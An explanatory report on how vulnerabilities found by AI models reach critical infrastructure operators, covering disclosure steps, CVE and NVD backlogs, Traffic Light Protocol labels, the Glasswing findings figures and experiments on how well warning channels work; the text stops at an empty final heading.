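# Getting AI-found vulnerabilities to critical infrastructure operators: sector centres, national CERTs or new bodies

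## What happens between finding a flaw and protecting the operator?

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw in software or equipment, first to whoever can fix the product and then to the people who run it. AI models now find such flaws faster than anyone can fix them, and many of the flaws are in systems that support power, water, hospitals and banks. Several institutions could pass the findings to the operators of those systems: the sharing centres that industries run for their own members, national cybersecurity agencies, and newer bodies that governments and companies have set up.

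In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for software makers, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies define a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the weakness. A patch is an update that removes the weakness. A mitigation leaves it in place but lowers the risk, for instance by disconnecting a device from the internet. A zero-day is a flaw that defenders did not know about, so the maker has had zero days to work on it. Some people use the term only for flaws that attackers are already using.

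Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go without for long, and an operator is an organisation that runs part of it. Operators can be small. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. Such organisations mostly run products made by others, and only the maker can repair them. The maker may be a commercial vendor or the volunteers who maintain an open-source project.

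### One flaw, step by step

In an invented example, a small company makes a controller that starts and stops the pumps at water utilities. The controller is operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes rather than office tasks such as email and billing. A security researcher gives an AI model a copy of the controller's firmware, the software built into the device. The model flags an apparent flaw in the password check that would let anyone who can reach the controller over the network change the pump settings by sending a malformed login request.

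A flaw reported by a model is only a claim at first, and models also flag faults that turn out to be harmless. To confirm it, the researcher has to get hold of a controller and try the attack. Many findings go no further than this, sometimes just because the finder is busy. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has handled disclosure cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) accepts that a finder may reasonably do nothing.

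If the attack works, the researcher writes a report to the maker. *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023) suggests including the product and its affected versions, the steps or code that reproduce the fault, an estimate of the damage, and the date the researcher plans to publish. The recommendations were written for US federal agencies, but the list would work just as well for the pump company. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker first and the public only once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The period in between, when the flaw is kept private, is called an embargo.

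The maker may not answer. CERT/CC staff often meet makers who have no way of receiving a report from outside. Some are small or new. Others have deep engineering experience and strong safety skills but have never understood what connecting their products to a network involves. The pump company could easily be both. A coordinator, a third party that passes reports along and settles the timing, can then step in. CERT/CC treats about two weeks of silence as one reason to do so, and a flaw that affects several makers as another. That would happen here if the faulty password check were in a component that other controller companies also buy.

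In the United States, staff at Idaho National Laboratory support CISA in this work. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes the process. An analyst searches existing records and old cases to check that the flaw is new, then puts the researcher in touch with the maker and asks the maker to confirm the claim. The preferred channel for these discussions is VINCE, an online platform for such cases. (A banner on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* announced a successor, VINCE-NT, which CISA planned to launch on 17 September 2026 and to require for all reports to the agency after 17 November.) If either side stops cooperating, a laboratory team can do the testing itself.

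The maker then has to write the fix, because nobody else can do it properly. Bean's team negotiates between the maker's development cycle and the researcher's publication deadline, leaving time for the patch to roll out. If no patch is possible, the team looks for mitigations, preferably on the maker's advice and otherwise on the researcher's or the laboratory's. When a good mitigation is ready before the patch, Schaffer and colleagues recommend publishing it in its own advisory, then issuing a second advisory when the fix arrives.

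An advisory is a public notice that describes the flaw and the remedy. It usually comes with a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed flaw one identifier so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, often including the maker, assign the numbers. CISA counted more than 460 such organisations in 2025.

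The public record can be late, thin or wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to try to add severity scores and product lists to every CVE entry in its own database. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) stopped trying to cover every entry in April. Entries outside its priority classes now wait with no set date unless a user writes in to ask. Makers can also understate how serious a flaw is. In June 2026 Citrix said a flaw in its NetScaler network products could knock them out of service. In August researchers at watchTowr Labs showed that it let an outsider without an account run code on them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, estimates that anyone who trusted Citrix's wording had put off the fix for roughly eight weeks.

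Even a correct advisory from the pump company doesn't reach the utility automatically. It is posted on the company's website and on CISA's, and someone at the utility has to read it there or hear of it from a dealer or a colleague. That person also has to know that the utility owns the controller, which a contractor may have installed fifteen years ago.

Installing the patch is also slow. A cloud provider can often update most of its customers quickly, but CERT/CC staff point out that repairing an embedded device may require a firmware upgrade or a physical replacement, and neither can be counted on to happen soon, or at all. The utility may have to stop a pump and send a technician. Until then, if someone has told it to, the utility can put the controller behind a firewall or switch off remote access.

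### The report and the notice

After someone finds a flaw, a report goes to the maker, who can fix the product, and a separate notice goes to the operator, who has to apply the fix. Discussions of disclosure tend to conflate the two, and most of the disagreement about who should pass on AI findings is easier to understand when they are treated separately.

A table in CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* sets out who does what in each phase of disclosure, and shows how little the deployer's work overlaps with everyone else's. The column for the deployer, CERT/CC's word for whoever must install the fix, is blank for discovery, reporting, validation and remediation. In the last phase, deployment, the deployer has a role but the finder, the maker and the coordinator do not.

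Reports and notices also differ in content. A report needs enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the attack, while a notice needs enough for a utility to tell whether it has the affected model and what to do about it. Schaffer and colleagues warn against including so much detail in a notice that it helps an attacker.

Handling reports and handling notices also require different skills. Handling reports takes analysts who can test firmware, a few good contacts inside makers' security teams, discretion, and patience with deadlines. Handling notices takes up-to-date addresses for thousands of operators, some idea of which equipment they run, and enough standing that a plant manager opens the message. A coordinator could handle the pump case perfectly without knowing of a single utility that owns the controller, while a water association might know every plant manager in the state but have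 nobody who can read firmware. The maker could send the notice to its customers, but if it sells through dealers, it may not know where its controllers ended up.

Official guidance mostly covers how flaws are reported. The guide from CISA and its partners is for makers, and most of it concerns their dealings with researchers. Its main advice on informing customers is to publish a clear, machine-readable advisory on a page that requires no login. This is sensible, but operators still have to check for the advisory themselves.

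### Four kinds of carrier

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body that shares security information within one sector. WaterISAC would be a natural place for American water utilities that belong to it to hear about the flaw in the pump controller.

A national CERT (computer emergency response team, also called a CSIRT) is a body, usually public, that handles warnings and coordination for a country. In the United States, CISA does much of this work. These agencies can help get flaw reports to makers and makers' advisories to operators, since they coordinate cases with makers and repeat the advisories on their own websites.

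A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders, checks and ranks them, and passes them on. The White House (2026) launched the American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by lawyers at the firm Wiley, quotes CISA guidance under which Gold Eagle receives reports of AI-found vulnerabilities, validates them and removes duplicates, while ordinary reports still go through the older route.

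In an industry programme, an AI developer, software company or security firm uses its own models to search products for flaws and decides whom to tell. It has the findings first, but it may have no relationship with a small-town utility.

### Embargoes and the Traffic Light Protocol

During an embargo, the maker, the researcher and perhaps a coordinator know about the flaw, but the utility does not. A coordinator can warn chosen operators early so that they can disconnect the controller before a patch exists, but then more people know about the flaw and might leak it. Whoever sends the warning needs a way to tell recipients who they may share it with.

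The usual way is the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a set of four labels that security teams put at the top of a message. One of the labels also has a stricter form. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard.

| Label | Who may have the message | What it would mean for the pump notice |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | The utility's security manager may read it but not brief the technician |
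| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The manager may brief the technician |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A security firm may warn the utilities it protects |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not over public channels | The utility may tell neighbouring utilities but not post it online |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Anyone may publish it |

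WaterISAC's news item *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) is an everyday example, with the CLEAR label in its title.

Notices with the same label can reach very different numbers of operators, depending on who receives them first and how FIRST defines the label's terms. For a team with national responsibility, FIRST counts the team's constituents as clients. A national CERT that receives the pump notice under AMBER can therefore warn every constituent utility that needs to know, but under AMBER+STRICT it can share the notice only within its own organization. The same standard allows an "organization" to be as broad as the whole membership of a sharing body, so an ISAC might pass even an AMBER+STRICT notice to all its members if the source accepts that reading.

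The labels are not legally binding, and FIRST says the protocol is "not a formal classification scheme". It works because people who ignore the labels stop receiving messages. A recipient who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the source.

### What AI discovery changes

AI makes flaws much easier to find, and it has increased both the number of findings and the pace at which they arrive. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant used an AI system to find more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one engagement. Each flaw needs its own validation, and each one in someone else's product also needs a report and a maker willing to read it.

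Several people now find the same flaw at about the same time. In April 2026 Jacob Bachmeyer argued on oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, that defenders should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because another person who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, backed this up, reporting that independent groups using AI were sending the company the same flaws while the embargo was still running. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs reported to the Samba file-sharing project are reported more than once. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* says Linus Torvalds has also complained of many duplicate reports on the kernel's security list.

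These are maintainers' impressions, all from open-source projects, whose code anyone can download and feed to a model. Firmware for a pump controller is harder to get, so the overlap there may well be smaller. Simultaneous discovery can also happen without AI. In May 2026, a second finder cut short the embargo on a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag. *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that this finder told iTnews no AI was involved.

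Bachmeyer's argument seems to favour publishing at once. But language models also make it easier to work backwards from a patch or an announcement to a working exploit, which Bagnall gives as a reason to keep coordinating the fixes, if not the disclosure. Attackers can start working on the patch the day it comes out, so if the utility's technician visits three months later, the pumps will be exposed for most of that time.

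AI-found flaws go through the same steps at the maker and the operator as any others. A model may draft the patch for the pump controller, but the company still has to test it on real hardware and release it, and the utility still has to install it. Luta Security, a consultancy that advises on disclosure programmes, wrote after Gold Eagle's launch that "vulnerabilities don't resolve just because someone has identified them". Some never get a patch, which is why CISA's *The Patch Factory*, a one-page chart of the whole process, includes countermeasures alongside updates. If the pump company has gone out of business, only the utility is left to notify.

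## How many flaws is AI finding, and where do they pile up?

By the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries published since January, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI-assisted searching is the main cause, behind "a majority of what we're seeing". The exact number of flaws found with AI is unknown because finders don't have to say in a CVE entry whether they used a model.

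Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites counts by Talos, Cisco's security research unit, of the advisories in Microsoft's monthly patch releases. Before June, Microsoft averaged about 100 a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, and attackers were already using one of the October flaws when the patches came out. Talos expects the surge to level off once models have worked through the world's old code. That may be right, though a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one missed.

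VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% and says it has held steady. Since the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a similar finding from Google, that exploitation grew by almost 100%. The Talos figures agree less well, with CVE entries rising 105% but additions to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws confirmed in attacks, rising only 37%. VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, so its count need not match CISA's. By either count, defenders have more exploited flaws to deal with than a year ago.

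Attackers don't seem to exploit AI-found flaws more often than others. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of them, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But most of these flaws are new, so attackers have had less time to exploit them.

### From candidate to patch at Project Glasswing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes running totals of the flaws it finds in open-source software, so outsiders can follow them from discovery to patch. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners a model called Mythos to search critical software for flaws. On 22 May it announced more than 10,000 candidate flaws of high or critical severity. By then reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings as real, including 1,094 of high or critical severity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s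 Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. Maintainers had patched 97.

Claude's severity ratings look too high. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

The table below compares the totals on the day of that announcement with the November totals on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. Lang copied down two of the May figures, and the third comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

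| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | +3 |

Over those five months, Anthropic's models produced about 91 candidate flaws a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. The number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. These totals leave out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly.

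Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a line for each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's November review of the ledger was harsh. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the 7,349 entries: 217 fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. About 4% of the 5,083 live reports are labelled "fixed".

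The dashboard shows 629 of 5,087 findings patched, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the 629 with the ledger's 217 and explains that the 217 are the patched findings that also have "fixed" status in the ledger. Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, which is probably why the ledger can still list a patched flaw as "reported". VulnCheck counts only 15 new fixes between its September and November reviews, while the dashboard total rose from 421 to 629. The 12% figure is the better measure of how many of these flaws now have a patch.

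VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates, which went from two to well over 1,600 in the same two months. It takes the jump as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic sits on them. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. There is better evidence for VulnCheck's worry in its September review, in which Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out, and has a commercial interest in the subject.)

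Neither percentage shows how long the open reports have been waiting, since an unfixed report sent in October counts the same as one sent in May. The ledger had 2,096 open reports in September and 4,866 in November, so at least 2,770 of the current ones, more than half, entered it in between. Many may still be inside the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before publication, but the entry dates can't confirm this because Anthropic updates the ledger in bulk. A low fix rate also doesn't prove that maintainers are slow, since some will have looked at a report and decided that it needs no fix. "Patched" means only that a maintainer has released a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee people have installed it.

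### The National Vulnerability Database stops analysing every entry

In April, NIST stopped trying to add severity scores and product lists to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its staff had completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. The same output would cover about two-fifths of the first 100,000 entries of 2026.

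Since 15 April, NIST has prioritised three groups of flaws for analysis, according to AlgeriaTech. The first two are flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day, and flaws in software that the federal government uses. The third is flaws in "critical software" as an earlier executive order defines it, roughly products with high privileges, control over networks or access to sensitive data. NIST labels all other entries "lowest priority" and has moved the unanalysed backlog from before March into an unscheduled category. It concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

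For an operator, the product list is probably the greater loss. A water utility with a good inventory can use software to match it against the lists and find the entries that concern its equipment. Without a list, someone has to read the description and work out whether it refers to the device in the pump house. If that device comes from a small manufacturer, the flaw may fall outside NIST's priority groups until attackers have used it and CISA has added it to the catalogue.

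A missing NIST severity score often matters less, because the maker may have supplied one, in which case NIST no longer routinely adds its own. But an operator who relies on the maker's score has no independent score to check it against when the maker plays down a flaw, as Citrix did in June. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

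### Seventy notices for each one that mattered

Suppose a channel sent every operator a notice for every recorded flaw. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, or 1,400, each operator would get about 71 notices for every exploited flaw. At this year's pace, each would get more than 300 notices a day. The person who reads them at a small utility probably also runs the pumps, and would soon stop reading them.

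Operators can't be sent only the 1,400 flaws that attackers will use, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that attacks on real systems concentrate in a small subset of CVEs. Methods exist for ranking flaws by likelihood of attack, but they give only probabilities. Suppose a hypothetical filter forwards one flaw in ten and catches nine-tenths of those that attackers go on to use. It would send 10,000 notices, about eight for each one that mattered, which is a great improvement on forwarding everything, but it would miss 140 flaws that attackers did use.

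The 1.4% is a minimum, because it counts only attacks that someone noticed, and attackers won't start using some of this year's flaws until next year or later.

An operator can reduce the number of notices it has to review, without predicting what attackers will do, by ignoring those about products it doesn't own. A utility with 40 kinds of device needs notices about only those 40. A channel could do this sorting for its members if it knew what they ran and which products each flaw affected, but NIST no longer promises to list the affected products for every flaw.

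### Days to attack, months to patch

Published estimates of the time between disclosure and attack run from less than nothing to nine months, mainly because they measure different things.

The security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. On average the attacks came three days after public disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation fell within the first week, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). These figures cover only the flaws attackers chose to exploit, not the great majority they leave alone. AI may not account for much of the speed yet, because only 8% of the threat reporting that Rapid7 tracked described attackers using AI in their operations.

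*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) measures the time from publication to confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. The median was 272 days. About 23% were listed within a week of publication, and 47% took more than a year. Two things push the median up. Heaton dates exploitation from CISA's listing, which can come long after the first attack, and the catalogue started only in 2021 and included flaws that were already years old.

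In March, the security firm Mandiant said that exploits came seven days before patches on average, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Attackers can skew the average this way by using some flaws well before a patch exists.

The starting dates are also unreliable. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87% of its recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An error of a day or two would distort a three-day average far more than a nine-month median.

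The ratings firm Moody's, using data from Bitsight, found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate most of this year's surge. They also cover organisations in general, and a utility that has to stop a pump to update its controller may well take longer.

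Rapid7's three days and Moody's 87 are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over a few dozen flaws and the second is a median over a different and much broader set. Heaton's distribution is more useful. About 30% of the exploited flaws were in CISA's catalogue within a month of publication, before an organisation patching at the median speed would have fixed them. For the 47% that took more than a year, the same organisation would have patched at least nine months before CISA confirmed an attack. A fast notice therefore helps with flaws that attackers exploit immediately, but for the old ones it would help more to go back to the operators who did nothing the first time.

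### Is checking still the bottleneck?

Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step", and by November its six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same shortage of human review and announces a free scanner for maintainers. Projects that join can check the findings themselves, and Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

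KIberblick, written by the person who runs a small AI scanning project, also favours checking findings before reporting them. The project reproduced all 120 of its findings before reporting them to 15 software projects, and maintainers have fixed 80%. Each software project received eight findings on average, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the higher fix rate is not simply due to maintainers getting fewer reports. Better checking may explain it, but so may easier projects or reports that maintainers have had longer to fix.

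Others think validation is no longer the main problem. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the concern about it is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have learned to use models like Mythos to separate real flaws from nonsense. Lorenc's firm runs its own coordination project, so his view isn't neutral. But *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) also cites experts who see fixing as the real bottleneck. Anthropic's own numbers give this view some support. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so their reviews filtered out few of them.

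But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports the project published were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. They had nine still to assess. Anthropic's 94.2% includes bugs that were already known and bugs that maintainers won't fix. An outside firm can confirm that a malformed file crashes a program, but whether the crash is a security problem depends on how people use the program, which the maintainers usually know best. One project can't represent 680, but curl's experience shows that skipping the outside check can leave volunteers to do the work.

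Confirmed findings pile up too, so checking can't be the only obstacle. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,100 or so are duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the bugs it knows to be real. After a bug is reported, someone still has to write the patch.

Models don't yet make patching easy. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. Some covered only part of the vulnerable code, and others passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The models might do better on routine bugs.

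Large vendors can hire staff to handle much of this work. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft's October release was about 14 times its old average. For those products, the backlog is now in the patches that customers have to install. Volunteer projects don't have that kind of staff, and the companies that make pump controllers probably don't either.

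The largest backlog is still the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, but it may not be the most dangerous one for operators. An attacker has to find an unreviewed flaw independently, whereas a published patch shows where to look. Half of the exploited flaws in the Moody's data were still open after 87 days. Clearing the earlier backlogs faster would send operators more patches, but these figures give no evidence that operators can install them any sooner.

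## Do warnings get operators to act?

Warnings get more organisations to fix security flaws, though usually not many more, and most of the effect comes in the first few days. The evidence comes from field experiments in which researchers scan the internet for vulnerable machines, warn a random selection of the owners, and keep scanning to see who fixes the problem. The owners who aren't warned serve as a control group, which is needed because many owners fix flaws without a warning.

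### Heartbleed, 2014

An early test of warnings followed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014. On 24 April an academic team scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. The team left out embedded devices, 56% of the total, because their administrators probably had no way to install a fix. For the rest, it looked up abuse contacts, the addresses that network owners list for complaints in WHOIS, a public register. It emailed a random half of these contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May.

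One day after the first email, 20.6% of the warned contacts had patched at least one machine on their list, compared with 10.8% of those not yet emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second half caught up after getting its email, and both groups reached about 57%. By then the team had emailed everyone, so the experiment can't show whether the second half would have reached that level without a warning. The email clearly sped up patching, but it may not have raised the final total.

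The result says nothing about equipment like the pump controller, since the team had excluded it from the start.

### Direct contact or a national CERT?

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of delivering warnings about 45,770 industrial control devices that anyone could reach over the internet, roughly 180,000 machines with gaps in their firewalls, and roughly 84,000 servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic.

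The industrial devices had 2,563 abuse contacts. The researchers sent nothing to 657, the control group, and emailed 1,239 directly from the University of California, Berkeley, using three versions of the message. For another 174, they wrote to the national CERT of the country where the devices were. For the last 493, they asked US-CERT, the American government's response team at the time and now part of CISA, to pass the details to other countries' CERTs.

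The table shows the share of contacts that had fixed at least one machine two days later.

| Channel | Industrial devices | Firewall gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct email with full details | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| National CERTs | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| US-CERT | 1.0% | 1.4% |

After two weeks, contacts who got the detailed direct email about industrial devices had fixed them at three times the control group's rate. But even the most successful message got at most 18% of its recipients to act. None of the channels made a measurable difference for the traffic amplifiers, whose owners had also ignored earlier campaigns.

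The US-CERT group did no better than the contacts who heard nothing. Li and colleagues suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the list, and one national CERT that should have received it told them it hadn't. Some of the other national CERTs passed the warnings on and others seem to have ignored them, but the 174 industrial contacts were spread over 29 CERTs, and an average of six each is too few to rank them.

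The researchers tested whether a CERT would forward a list of addresses from a university it may never have dealt with. They didn't test how operators respond when their own government calls about a flaw it considers urgent, so the CERTs' poor results may not apply to that case. But a finder who sends results to a national CERT and assumes the operators will hear about them is relying on the step that failed here.

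The email sped up fixes only briefly. By the fifth day, the contacts warned about firewall gaps were fixing them no faster than the control group, while the industrial group kept some of its advantage for about ten days. A month later, the researchers sent a second email to half of those who had done nothing, and it had no effect. Getting operators who ignored an old notice to act will probably take more than repeating the email.

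The wording of the message mattered less than who received it. For industrial devices, the detailed message was about 56% more effective than the short one after two days, but the gap later shrank and was not statistically significant. Translating the message into German or Dutch made it less effective, apparently because some recipients thought an email in their own language from an American university was phishing.

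The researchers' warnings sometimes reached the wrong organisation. In the detailed-email group, five contacts were responsible for devices using DNP3, a protocol for automating power grids. All five were internet service providers, and none fixed anything within ten days. They would presumably have had to work out which customer owned the equipment and then persuade that customer to act.

### When the flaw is new

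National CERTs did better in an experiment by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, reported in *Hey, You Have a Problem*. In January 2016 they divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. They emailed generic mailboxes such as "webmaster" for one group, the domain's registered contact for another, and the hosting provider for a third. For the fourth they used "trusted third parties", which were the CERTs of 20 countries and two international security networks. The fifth was the control. They sent reminders after two and four weeks and took final measurements after about a month.

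Most of the sites ran old versions of the publishing software WordPress that had published flaws and available updates. Another 925 popular sites had flaws that the researchers had found themselves and that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

| Channel | Known WordPress flaws fixed | New flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic mailboxes | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered domain contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
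| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| CERTs and security networks | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| No warning | 23.3% | 2.2% |

A month of emails and reminders raised the fix rate for the known flaws by two or three percentage points compared with sending no warnings. Warnings about the new flaws made the fix rate several times higher, because hardly anyone fixes a flaw without knowing about it.

The CERTs' lead on new flaws is small. They account for 31 fixed sites out of 185, against 25 for the generic mailboxes, and no channel was significantly better than all the others. These sites were also running their own code, so the people who received the message often had to write the fix as well as install it. The new-flaw results are therefore closer to a test of reports to software makers than of notices to operators. The WordPress results are closer to the pump utility's situation, because someone else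 had already written the patch. In those results, the CERTs did about as well as the other channels.

Most warnings failed because they never reached someone who opened them. Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports, and only 2,064 (5.8%) were opened. About 40% of the sites whose owners read the report were then fixed. The CERTs and security networks appear to have received the warnings for 7,567 of their 8,773 WordPress sites, yet someone opened the report for only 601. For the new flaws, someone opened 70 of 185 reports. This rate may be higher because the intermediaries took more trouble over a short list of serious new findings, or because popular sites have more staff to read their mail.

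In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, a later experiment on more than 24,000 domains, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried phone calls and social media, but neither solved the problem. Fix rates in web studies have mostly stayed between 20% and 30%, and no channel has proved clearly better than the registered contact.

### From exposed machines to newly found flaws

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes telling people about a flaw that is already public from disclosing a new one, which needs a trusted channel. Most of the experimental evidence concerns warnings about public flaws. None of it shows how operators respond to a warning that arrives during an embargo, with a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label and no patch.

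The experiments were in some ways easier than warning operators about AI-found vulnerabilities. The researchers had seen the vulnerable machine in a scan, so they could tell its owner exactly which one to check. An outside scan won't find a pump controller behind a firewall, so the sender can only tell operators that they're affected if they own that model. Recipients in the experiments could also usually do what the message asked. Owners of the exposed industrial devices only had to block access from the internet, not install new firmware.

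In other ways they were harder, because the emails came from strangers and went to complaint mailboxes, where they competed with spam. A water utility might well pay more attention to its own association or to a supplier it has dealt with for years. So the fix rates are a poor guide to what a good channel could achieve. The losses as warnings pass from one inbox to the next are more likely to recur with infrastructure operators, because those losses have little to do with the kind of flaw.

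*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) reports a newer trial that addresses some of this. It covers 129 organisations, including shipowners, ports and ferry companies, drawn mainly from the membership lists of French professional bodies. The researchers sent reports to named people they had identified, instead of to a general mailbox. A sector body could do something similar for its members. But 129 organisations are too few to reveal a small effect, and the study covers web systems, not the equipment on ships and docks.

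### CISA's ransomware warnings

In January 2023 CISA began phoning and emailing operators directly under its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot. The agency looks for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use, and its regional staff contact the owners. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, the message includes the device's manufacturer, model and internet address, how CISA spotted it, and how to reduce the risk.

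CISA sent 1,754 notices in 2023, according to Greig's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. In 852 cases (49%), the owner afterwards patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline. Government bodies, including schools, received 641 of the notices and healthcare organisations 440.

This is far better than the 18% that Li and colleagues achieved, and some of the difference is probably real. A phone call from a federal agency about a flaw that criminals are using should carry more weight than an email from a university. But CISA had no control group, so it can't tell how many of the 852 would have acted anyway, and the number could be large. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, tested a harsher measure, cutting off a vulnerable device until its owner dealt with the problem. Of those owners, 87% fixed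 it, compared with 76% of those who only got an email and more than half of those who got no message. Most of the owners who were emailed would therefore probably have fixed the problem anyway.

CISA could cheaply run a fair test of whether its calls get owners to act. Its regional staff can't phone everyone at once, so some owners already have to wait. If the agency chose the order at random within each level of urgency and recorded who had fixed the flaw before being called, the owners still waiting would form a control group like the one in the Heartbleed study, without CISA delaying any warning on purpose.

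Greig also cites a CISA blog post in which officials said that organisations in the agency's free scanning service typically cut their exposure by 40% within a year. More than 7,600 organisations had joined. They had all volunteered, though, so they were probably keener than most to fix what the scans found.

### Why a plant may not patch

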